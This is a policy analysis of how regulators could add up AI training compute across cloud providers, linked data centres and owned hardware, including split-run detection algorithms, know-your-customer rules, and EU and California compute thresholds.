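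Smaller runs could be split to avoid the limit if it applied only to single sites, because the N × T relation would then hold for TPP as it does for FLOP. Five sites at the threshold would together supply 60 million TPP and could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than the EU's legal threshold. The rule addresses this by also counting capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster notes that the links can be digital, so the buildings need not be close together or share a private cable.

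**Which customers count together.** The available descriptions of the threshold differ on whether an operator should add together the computing power it provides to all its covered customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" when it introduces the licence requirement, but to "companies" when it discusses later changes of use. The law firms' summaries also differ: Morrison Foerster uses "companies", and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses "an entity".

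Suppose a data centre supplies 5 million TPP to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, none of them exceeds it. If it applies to their combined total, the 15 million TPP exceeds it and the data centre's chips need a licence.

The bureau's stated aim of preventing access at a level that can train or run advanced models supports the first reading, since three unrelated companies would not normally pool their chips. The second reading is much harder to evade by dividing work among customers that only appear to be unrelated. Section 744.24 of the export regulations, which contains the requirement, determines which reading is legally correct. An operator who keeps both totals will have the right figure under either reading.

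The **ultimate-parent test** applies to a company outside China if the company at the top of its ownership chain is Chinese. The test is older than the remote-access rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces it to November 2023 and reports that the government restated it in May 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the reason for the test, citing credible press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

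The test settles whether a customer is covered, but not necessarily whether two subsidiaries of the same parent count as one customer when their computing is measured. If the threshold applies to each entity separately, a group with several subsidiaries could have several allowances at one data centre. The rule's wording offers some protection, because it covers "direct or indirect" access and computing provided "to or for" a company. An operator who knew that two subsidiaries were working for their parent would have good reason to add their computing together. The bureau also expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, so operators should have the information they need to do this.

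No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a shopping site or social network shows each user. The bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which a provider's usage records do not show. ByteDance, for example, runs recommendation feeds and also develops language models, and it can use the same hardware for both. A provider would have to rely on the customer's word, or set aside particular machines for recommendations and check that the customer uses them for nothing else. An analyst should ask for the total both before and after any exemption.

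### Whether unrelated operators can be linked

One company's cloud regions could easily meet the rule's definition of linked data centres, which requires them to work as a unified whole. The definition is harder to apply when a customer rents from two competing companies and connects the sites with its own software.

These sites are arguably linked. In low-communication training, they divide the data between them to train one model and regularly synchronize their copies of it. The definition requires neither a minimum connection speed nor a common owner.

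The argument on the other side seems stronger. The customer connects the two sites, and the operators have not networked their facilities. Neither operator can move work to the other's machines, so it is a stretch to say that their data centres balance workloads as a unified whole. The knowledge requirement is another obstacle, because an operator who sees regular traffic to an outside address may not know how many chips are at the other end, and can't add capacity it doesn't know about. Morrison Foerster's advice is also directed at operators with several sites of their own. The firm suggests that they work out whether their sites count together, and consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest.

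Until the government clarifies the definition, a regulator should not assume that the definition adds up capacity across unrelated operators. This gap exists only when a customer divides training in parallel. A customer who trained at the two companies in turn would need the full cluster at each, and a large enough run would put both companies over the threshold even if no one linked their records. Closing the gap would require a limit on each customer's total across all operators, and enforcing that limit would require someone to match the customer's records at different companies.

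Most of the published criticism concerns the rule's legal basis and origins. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". But Wiley's alert cites a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows this position considerably but does not overturn it. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments contestable. An operator that relied on the old opinions might therefore dispute whether it ever needed a licence.

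The rule's drafting was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

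These complaints do not show that 12 million TPP is too high or too low, though Morrison Foerster lists the threshold among the main subjects for industry to raise in the public consultation. Gayed approves of the overall change, arguing that restricting particular customers is better than limiting chips worldwide.

### Two earlier US designs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed two reporting duties, one for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and one for clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. The order counted machines as one cluster only if they were in a single data centre. It had no clause for combining data centres, so two neighbouring ones counted as two clusters even if they trained one model.

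The cluster threshold was also too high to support the model threshold. It was set at 10^20 operations per second, which is the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The example run needs only about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so a customer could have done all of it in one building, without dividing it, and the cluster would not have been reportable. The order relied on the developer to report the model.

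The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the supply of chips instead. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, and officials were to review applications based on the country, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave many countries an allocation of TPP. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still required exporters to apply separately for each country with an allocation. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

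Under this system's exception for small orders, a recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) in a calendar year without using any of its country's allocation. Counting by recipient was better than counting by building, because a company that spread its chips among several data centres still had only one allowance.

But the allowance had both weaknesses described earlier. It reset every January, and chips last for years, so a recipient that used the full allowance three times would have had more than 80 million TPP installed. Each recipient also had its own allowance, and the country's allocation did not limit the number of recipients.

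For certain large shipments, the rule used a running total instead. According to a Hogan Lovells summary on JD Supra, the recipient had to certify that it would not pass on the chips, or rent out access to them, outside 18 approved places. Once the cumulative TPP exceeded 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, the government had to receive the certificate before the first export. Dividing a large order into several deliveries would not have lowered this total.

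| Design | What it counted | Level in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Added across sites? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Machines in one data centre | 1.6 billion, at 16 bits | 101,000 | No | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | Chips delivered to one recipient | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Yes, for the same recipient | Calendar year |
| Remote-access rule | Capacity provided to covered customers | 12 million | 758 | Yes, if the sites are linked | None |

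The remote-access rule's threshold is more than 100 times lower than the executive order's, partly because the two had different purposes. The order was meant to collect information from companies across the United States, so a low threshold would have produced many reports. The remote-access rule applies to a much smaller group of customers, so its threshold can start at 758 chips.

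## Combining provider records and finding a divided run

A low trigger can make every cloud report its part of a divided run, but the reports may appear to describe unrelated customers. A regulator combines them in six steps. The table shows these steps for the example run of 10^26 FLOP, three-quarters of which took place in the clouds.

| Step | Result in the example, if it works | What can go wrong |
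|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer and its ultimate owner | Each cloud records the same parent company | False details, subsidiaries, resellers |
| Match the customer across providers | Three records under one name | Inconsistent identifiers, providers abroad |
| Convert usage to FLOP | 3, 2.5 and 2 × 10^25 | Wrong utilisation or number format |
| Sum over the look-back window | 7.5 × 10^25 | The same hours appear in two reports |
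| Look for linked workloads | Signs that the three jobs trained one model | Faint traffic, innocent explanations |
| Ask the customer, or inspect | 10^26, including the owned cluster | Untrue or incomplete answers |

### Verifying the customer and its owner

Among customers this large, real subsidiaries are probably a bigger problem than false names and addresses. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on chips has to negotiate contracts with the provider's staff, but it may still sign as the parent company at one cloud and as a subsidiary at another. If each of the three clouds identifies the ultimate owner correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three records will be right only 73% of the time.

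In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment source and contact details, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it.

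This definition works well for a company controlled by one founder. A listed company with thousands of shareholders may have no 25% owner, and different managers may control its subsidiaries. The ultimate-parent test in US export controls is more useful for combining records because it identifies the company at the top of the chain. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users.

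The 2024 proposal would have required US providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran equivalent identity checks, and to certify those checks to the government every year. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a failure would have had 30 days to end the relationship. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal's definition of a provider ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. The objection matters for measurement because a cloud that sells through a reseller may have a record of the chip-hours but not the end customer's name.

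The proposal would also have required reports on the training of certain large AI models. Each report would have identified the customer and its owners and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. A regulator could have added up the operations and used the dates to see whether one job began as another ended.

The reports would still have missed many divided runs. They covered only training for foreign persons, and the identity checks did not apply if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. Heim and colleagues recommend extending record-keeping to domestic customers who use compute at frontier levels.

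A provider's duty to report also depended on its "knowledge" that a transaction could result in training a covered model. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that, as in export law, this included awareness of a high probability. But Cloud A, which hosts 30% of the example run and can't read the code, might not know what the finished model will be.

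The proposal required providers to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used, but it did not require a running total of each customer's chip-hours. Two providers could therefore have complied fully without either having a total ready to add to the other's.

The proposal never became a working system. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, reported that officials hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the Department of Commerce text as proposed and not enacted, and there is no sign that it has since been finalized or formally withdrawn. By that March, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports, but the identity checks were also based on an order he had signed in January 2021.

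Export controls have since introduced some customer checks. The January 2026 rule that eased the review of certain chip exports to China requires the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must also list any intended cloud users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. Such a list would help a regulator match names but would not show how much compute each user consumed.

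### Matching one customer across providers

Company names are poor identifiers because spellings and abbreviations vary. Registration numbers are better, and so is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators use to identify companies. Shared payment accounts or IP addresses can suggest that two customers with different codes are connected.

The regulator can overstate the total by matching too loosely and merging unrelated companies, or understate it by matching too strictly and missing a subsidiary. In the example, missing the customer's subsidiary at Cloud B would lower the combined total from 7.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Asking the companies usually reveals a false match, but nobody asks about a match the regulator missed. It therefore makes sense to search loosely and have a person confirm the results before anyone acts on them.

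National borders limit the search. Allison and Triolo put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, so a US regulator could reach much of the market through three companies, but not all of it. If Cloud C were a foreign company with no US operations, the regulator would count only 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example.

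Allison and Triolo describe an alternative in which developers report to their own governments, which then share selected information under agreed criteria. Cloud providers would confirm that a developer had filed its report, but they would not routinely send Washington details of foreign companies' training runs. This would ease concerns about sovereignty, but the figures would come from the developers, who have a reason to underreport. A government would also need to compare the developer's total with the chip-hours in the cloud providers' records.

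Foreign governments have reasons to be wary of a US-run scheme. Allison and Triolo cite a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". A 2018 US law that made it easier for American courts to obtain data from servers abroad had already caused a backlash in France.

Competition also makes it harder to combine records. Anthropic already worries about what each supplier can learn from its usage, and suppliers would learn much more if they exchanged customer totals directly. A central body could collect the totals without sharing them. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers, but so few developers use this much compute that someone in the industry could often guess which one a large total belonged to.

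Heim and colleagues expect oversight to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. This holds if the compute threshold for oversight is high, but a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP would also cover many smaller companies.

Private matching uses cryptography and can reduce how much the providers reveal to each other. In a simple version, each cloud uses a one-way function to turn its customers' identifiers into scrambled codes, and the clouds compare the codes. But lists of company identifiers are public, so anyone who sees the codes could run a whole list through the same function and find which company each code belongs to.

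A technique called private set intersection avoids this. Cloud A scrambles its codes again using a secret number, *a*, and Cloud B does the same with its own secret number, *b*. They exchange the results and each applies its secret to the other's list. If *h* is the code for one company, both routes give the same answer:

(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

Two matching results reveal a shared customer. Neither cloud can read the rest of the other's list, because it doesn't know the other's secret.

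The providers can also add up a customer's usage without disclosing their individual figures. Suppose the regulator picks a random number, 40, and sends it to Cloud A. Cloud A adds the customer's usage there, 3 in units of 10^25 FLOP, and passes 43 to Cloud B. Cloud B adds 2.5 and passes 45.5 to Cloud C, which adds 2 and returns 47.5 to the regulator. The regulator subtracts 40 to get the total, 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Clouds A and C could work out Cloud B's figure by comparing the number A sent with the number C received, so a real system would need a more secure version of this method.

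These methods protect confidentiality but do not improve the data. They won't connect a parent to a subsidiary that has a different identifier, and they include any wrong figures in the total. They also make mistakes harder to find, because a regulator who sees only the total can't check whether two providers counted the same chips.

The 2024 proposal encouraged providers to form a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics", which would also have helped smaller companies take part. The consortium was meant to detect malicious cyber activity, and the proposal did not direct members to add up customers' compute. Joining would have counted in favour of exempting a provider from the identity-check programme, so the incentive to share data could have weakened the identity records needed for matching.

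### Adding the figures without counting twice

Providers should send the regulator chip-hours, chip models, number formats and any measured utilisation, and the regulator should convert these to FLOP. If each provider does its own conversion, differences in their assumptions affect the total. Suppose Cloud B assumes 60% utilisation while the others use the true figure of 40%. Cloud B then reports 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^25, which raises the combined total from 7.5 × 10^25 to 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP for the same amount of computation.

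Double counting has a similar effect. It can happen when a provider resells capacity, when one company owns the chips and another operates them, or when one cloud rents capacity from another. Each report should therefore identify the data centre, the block of chips and the dates. If two reports cover the same chips for the same hours, the regulator should keep only one.

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that discovered a mistake would have had 15 days to file a corrected report. A database would need to replace the original report with the corrected one, because adding them together would count both versions.

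The result is still only an upper limit on the compute that any single run used at these three clouds, because the regulator has measured the customer's total compute and has not yet identified a run.

### How banks deal with divided cash

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. If a US bank knows that several cash transactions are by or for the same person and together exceed the $10,000 reporting level in one business day, it must treat them as one. The bank therefore adds up a customer's deposits at different branches, much as a cloud provider can add up a customer's compute across accounts and regions.

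The US cash-reporting rule does not add up deposits at different banks. Someone who pays $9,000 into each of four banks triggers no cash report at any of them, just as Clouds A, B and C can each stay below a trigger. US law deals with this partly through the offence of structuring, which makes it a crime to split transactions at one or more institutions to avoid a report, even if the money is lawful. Banks must also report suspicious activity, including transactions that seem designed to avoid a cash report.

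The offence depends on purpose, so prosecutors have to show why the customer divided the money. An equivalent compute offence would need similar evidence, since developers have many ordinary reasons for using several clouds. The only similar provision in the 2024 proposal was in its definition of a transaction, which included arrangements designed to evade the government's special restrictions on particular foreign customers or countries but did not mention those designed to stay below a reporting level.

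Banks in several countries can also share information:

| System | What is shared | When |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act | Banks search their records for names the Treasury sends | When investigators suspect terrorism or money laundering |
| US, section 314(b) of the same act | Banks may exchange customer information, with protection from lawsuits | When they suspect terrorism or money laundering |
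| Singapore, COSMIC | Six large banks exchange customer information on a central-bank platform | When a customer shows several warning signs |
| Netherlands, TMNL | Five banks pooled business customers' transactions under coded identities | Routinely, without prior suspicion |

COSMIC began in April 2024. TMNL, which began in 2020, looked for patterns that no single bank could see. It was the closest match to what compute oversight needs, but it also faced the most serious legal problems. Dutch privacy authorities objected to the mass monitoring of bank customers. In 2024 the EU adopted anti-money-laundering rules that allow banks to share information mainly about higher-risk customers, and the banks then wound the project down.

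A system like COSMIC intrudes less on ordinary customers, but it would often fail to find a divided training run. Cloud A sees a customer that pays its bills and uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is no warning sign. The divided run becomes visible only after someone combines the providers' records. A section 314(a) request would work better once a regulator had a customer's name, because the regulator could ask every cloud about that customer without building a permanent database.

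Banking also shows how many alerts such systems can produce. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, a US trade group, published a survey of 19 banks. In one year, the banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. The group represents companies that pay for this work, so it had an interest in showing that the burden was heavy. Compute oversight would involve far fewer customers, but each false alarm could expose a developer's confidential plans.

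### An algorithm for finding divided runs

Seferis and Fist offer the most detailed method for identifying suspected runs from customer totals. They argue that detection is probably feasible if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | How well it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training | Plausible at the frontier, weaker for runs near a legal threshold, which need far fewer chips |
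| Providers can record each workload's hardware, duration, bandwidth and outside traffic without reading customer data | Largely true, though detailed measurements vary by provider |
| Providers can verify who their customers are | Partly true; the general US requirement remained a proposal |
| Providers can report large workloads and their owners to each other or to a central body | Technically possible but not routine |
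| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Likely while chips and methods keep improving quickly |

The fifth assumption makes the task easier because the method doesn't have to catch every run. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if avoiding detection made a run take at least three years, since other developers would have moved ahead by then.

**Sorting workloads.** The first algorithm sorts each workload using three thresholds: total operations (C), operations per second (R) and bandwidth between machines (B). It labels a workload "training" if the customer declares it as training or if it reaches all three thresholds. Any other workload is "potentially training" if it reaches one or two thresholds and "non-training" if it reaches none. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 so that the parts of a divided run still reach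 it.

They argue that disguising a workload can't defeat this test, because fake activity can only add to the computing that real training needs. This argument is convincing for the number of operations, which the provider estimates from the hardware and hours it bills for, but less certain for the other measurements. Heim and colleagues think customers could alter a workload to avoid some checks on power and bandwidth, though this would probably reduce performance.

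**Combining workloads.** The second algorithm takes all of one customer's possible training workloads and examines every time interval between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. It does three things:

- It adds up workloads that follow one another, whether or not any data passed between them.
- It adds up simultaneous workloads that exchange more than a set amount of data (D).
- It combines the two, for runs that use both kinds of division.

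A customer is marked for inspection if any of these sums reaches C, the threshold for total operations, or R, the threshold for speed. Here C is raised to the legal threshold, 10^26 operations in this case, and R is low enough that a customer below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model.

A regulator would have to fix some details of the algorithm before using it. Its input is a list of workloads that are running or scheduled to run. Read literally, that excludes a stage that Cloud A finished before Cloud B began, so the list must also include completed work from the whole look-back window. The printed steps collect only workloads marked "potentially training", but the accompanying explanation makes clear that those marked "training" should be included too.

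The algorithm also checks every subset of a customer's workloads, and forty workloads have about a trillion subsets. For the test of total operations, the regulator can add up all the workloads first. If that total is below the threshold, every subset must be too.

### Running the algorithm on the example

A customer must average about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second to reach 10^26 FLOP in three years, so this calculation uses that figure for R. About 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation would provide that rate. The next table assumes that the three clouds run simultaneously for 100 days and that their internal networks exceed B.

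| Where the work runs | Total FLOP | Operations per second | Multiple of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 3 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 3.3 |
| Cloud B | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 2.7 |
| Cloud C | 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 2.2 |
| All three clouds | 7.5 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^18 | 8.2 |

The first algorithm marks all three workloads as training. The second marks the customer for inspection because of speed, and any one cloud's records would be enough for it to do so. The test of total operations fails even with all three sets of records, because they total 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26, and the owned cluster's operations are unreported.

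If the customer uses the clouds in turn, each cloud must supply the full cluster of about 29,000 chips, which runs at 11 times R. Adding the stages together again gives 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Detection therefore depends mostly on the speed test, which will also flag many customers who are not training a large model. A company that serves a finished model on 3,000 H100s would exceed R on its first day, after using only about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that there were 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, so at most about 5,900 customers could exceed R at once. The real number would be much lower because a few companies use so many of the chips. If a regulator scaled R down for the EU's 10^25 threshold, about 270 H100s would be enough to trigger an inspection.

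Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections to miss fewer runs. They assume the inspections would be manageable because few companies can pay for frontier training, but they don't measure how many there would be. They argue from assumptions and report no test on providers' records, no false-alarm rate and no detection rate. They point out that the workload data some cloud providers have published does not represent frontier training, so a realistic test would need the providers' cooperation.

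The method also starts with a single customer's identity, so any mistake in the earlier steps carries over into its results. If Cloud B lists the customer under a subsidiary that nobody has matched, the algorithm treats them as two customers and can't combine their work.

### What network traffic can show

Matching total operations to a customer doesn't require traffic records, but deciding whether simultaneous workloads belong to one run often does. Seferis and Fist would estimate D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a "few orders of magnitude" as a safety margin.

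A full exchange of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, so a run that exchanges updates at each of its 100,000 steps sends 20 petabytes from each site. Low-communication training can reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of 500.

| Pattern over 100 days | Exchanges | Data sent per site | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100,000 | 20 petabytes | 18.5 gigabits per second |
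| Every 500 steps | 200 | 40 terabytes | 37 megabits per second |

The choice of D now determines whether the low-communication run is noticed. The run exceeds the 20 terabytes that result from reducing 20 petabytes by a factor of 1,000, but not the 200 terabytes that result from a factor of 100.

Seferis and Fist are right that 40 terabytes is easy to measure, but it is harder to interpret because other transfers can add up to roughly the same volume. A low D would also flag a customer who downloads 10 trillion tokens of training text once, or one who backs up a 1.4-terabyte checkpoint to another provider twice a week.

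The timing is more revealing, because each site in the example would send 200 gigabytes about every 12 hours and receive a similar amount back. Seferis and Fist expect these regular exchanges to produce a recognisable pattern. By contrast, a backup mostly travels one way, and a dataset usually arrives once.

Kryś and colleagues are less confident and expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. They also argue that work on KYC schemes and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. Customers could weaken the traffic signal further, so a regulator can't treat a missing signal as evidence that two sites worked separately.

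The two papers mostly differ over whether providers will share their records. Seferis and Fist assume they will, while Kryś and colleagues say this sharing is missing. Kryś and colleagues still cite Seferis and Fist's work as a source of concrete proposals. The sceptical view is better supported for a single provider, because a provider can't see what the machines at the other end are doing.

With both providers' records, the regulator can check whether data left Cloud A just as it arrived at Cloud B, and whether both customers were running thousands of AI chips at the time. Repeated matches over weeks would be strong evidence that the two workloads are linked. Traffic records are therefore more useful for confirming a suspected link between two known workloads than for searching all cloud activity for unknown ones.

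Covenant-72B has since been trained with low-communication methods, which weakens one of Seferis and Fist's arguments. They doubted that such training would scale, because the tests they cite used models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Covenant-72B is much larger, though its training still used far less compute than the EU threshold.

Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if sites could train almost independently. This might be possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised sections. If developers could train those sections separately and combine them at the end, there might be too little traffic for D to detect. Seferis and Fist note that nobody had shown this to work at the frontier.

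When the regulator has already identified the customer, it should first add up all of the customer's simultaneous work, whether or not the sites exchange data. This gives a safe upper limit, which the regulator can then narrow using traffic. This method produces more false alarms than requiring a link first, but it doesn't leave out part of the customer's compute when the traffic signal is faint.

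### Asking the customer

If any of these tests raises a flag, the regulator should ask for a list of every site that contributed to the run, including the customer's own, with the dates, chip-hours and FLOP at each. It should also ask for the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, which allow a separate estimate of the total FLOP.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could require proof that a developer has notified the government of a large run before granting access to the chips. The provider could also limit a suspicious workload while officials review it, much as a financial company can hold a transaction. Cutting off a customer because of a traffic pattern alone would be hard to justify, since the traffic may come from a backup.

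An inspector may need to see training logs or checkpoints to confirm that several jobs produced one model. Providers normally can't read these, and customers will want to protect them. Confidential computing could eventually help. It uses protected areas of a chip to prove facts about a program without exposing its contents. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary features into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

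Until then, comparing two estimates is the most practical check. In the example, the estimate from parameters and tokens should be about 10^26 FLOP, while the clouds' records add up to 7.5 × 10^25. But Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree only to within a factor of two, so a missing quarter could be mistaken for measurement error. The regulator needs measured utilisation from the clouds and direct evidence of what the customer's own cluster did.

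## Counting owned hardware and other compute that no cloud reports

In the running example, the three clouds' records add up to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other 2.5 × 10^25 came from about 7,300 H100s that the customer owns and ran for 100 days. No provider billed for those 17.5 million chip-hours, but the seller has an invoice for the chips, the electricity supplier has meter readings, and the installers know where the machines are. Only the customer's logs give the number of operations, so a regulator has to start by asking the customer and then check the answer against the other sources.

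### Who owns the world's AI chips

Manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips. The table combines the two sources. The shares for SpaceX, for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and for everyone else are approximate and were calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

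| Owner | Share of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Do cloud invoices cover its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | About half |
| Meta | 10% | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 36% | Mostly |
| Chinese companies | 5%, without smuggled chips | Partly |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | 3% | No, until it began renting chips out in 2026 |
| Everyone else | 20% | Partly |

Large companies' internal use is the biggest gap in cloud records. The half of Google's AI computing power that is outside its cloud, together with Meta's and SpaceX's chips, makes up about a quarter of the world's total. These owners are at least easy to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used, although Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026.

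"Everyone else" covers smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories, and businesses that buy chips for control or data privacy. Their 20% is equivalent to about 4 million H100s, enough for more than 500 clusters the size of the customer's. Governments once knew more about large machines because they owned more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

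These estimates are useful for deciding where to look, but they are much too coarse to reveal one missing cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 between 842,000 and 1,717,000 H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. That range is 120 times as wide as the customer's whole cluster. Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI infers their computing power from their power capacity and spending.

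### What a developer must count

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both count compute for each model, which avoids the problem of provider totals. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The calculation doesn't depend on who owned the chips or where they were, so the customer in the example would have to declare 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

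A training run's compute count carries over when the run moves between sites. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model. If a developer starts from existing parameters or merges several models, the compute used to produce those earlier parameters counts too.

The guidelines don't include everything that appears on an invoice, however:

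| Computation | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Main training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns | No |
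| Training a separate model to score the new model's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

A developer's cloud records can therefore show more compute than it declared even when both figures are correct, so an analyst should first ask how many chip-hours the developer used for the excluded work.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The total also includes operations on whole numbers, whereas the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer could reasonably arrive at different totals for the same model under the California and EU rules.

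Leaving out the owned cluster's quarter of the compute matters more in California than in the EU. The clouds' 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP is already more than seven times the EU threshold, so the omission would not change the model's classification there. In California, it would make the model appear well below the threshold, when its true total is right at the limit.

California also collects less information. The California Legislature (2025) summarises the main duties as publishing safety frameworks, disclosing transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents. These duties do not include reporting a model's training compute, so the state depends heavily on developers to recognise that the law applies to them.

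*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that EU rules can still apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the rules can cover a model used only internally if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. This matters for owned hardware because a model that a company trains on its own chips and never releases may leave no cloud invoice or public announcement.

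### Checking the declaration

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. An official can therefore have the planned total while the clouds' rolling totals are still growing. If the plan was for 10^26 FLOP and the clouds' figures stop at 7.5 × 10^25, the official knows to ask where the rest of the training took place.

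The notification contains little that anyone can check. It gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and describes the method. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A customer who forgot the owned cluster and declared 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be off by 33% of that figure, just outside the margin. The margin is meant for imprecise estimates, not omitted sites, but an official could not tell from the total alone whether the estimate was imprecise or a site had been left out.

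The developer must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used and the energy consumed. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation and compare both figures with records from outside the company. If it also had a list of the sites used for the run, the Office could match the rented sites to provider records and identify exactly which part of the compute only the developer had reported.

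The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, but does not list a power to inspect data centres. The office sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

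Staffing may be a tighter limit than legal powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. Reconciling compute across every site used to train each model would be a lot of work for a team that also has to assess what the models can do.

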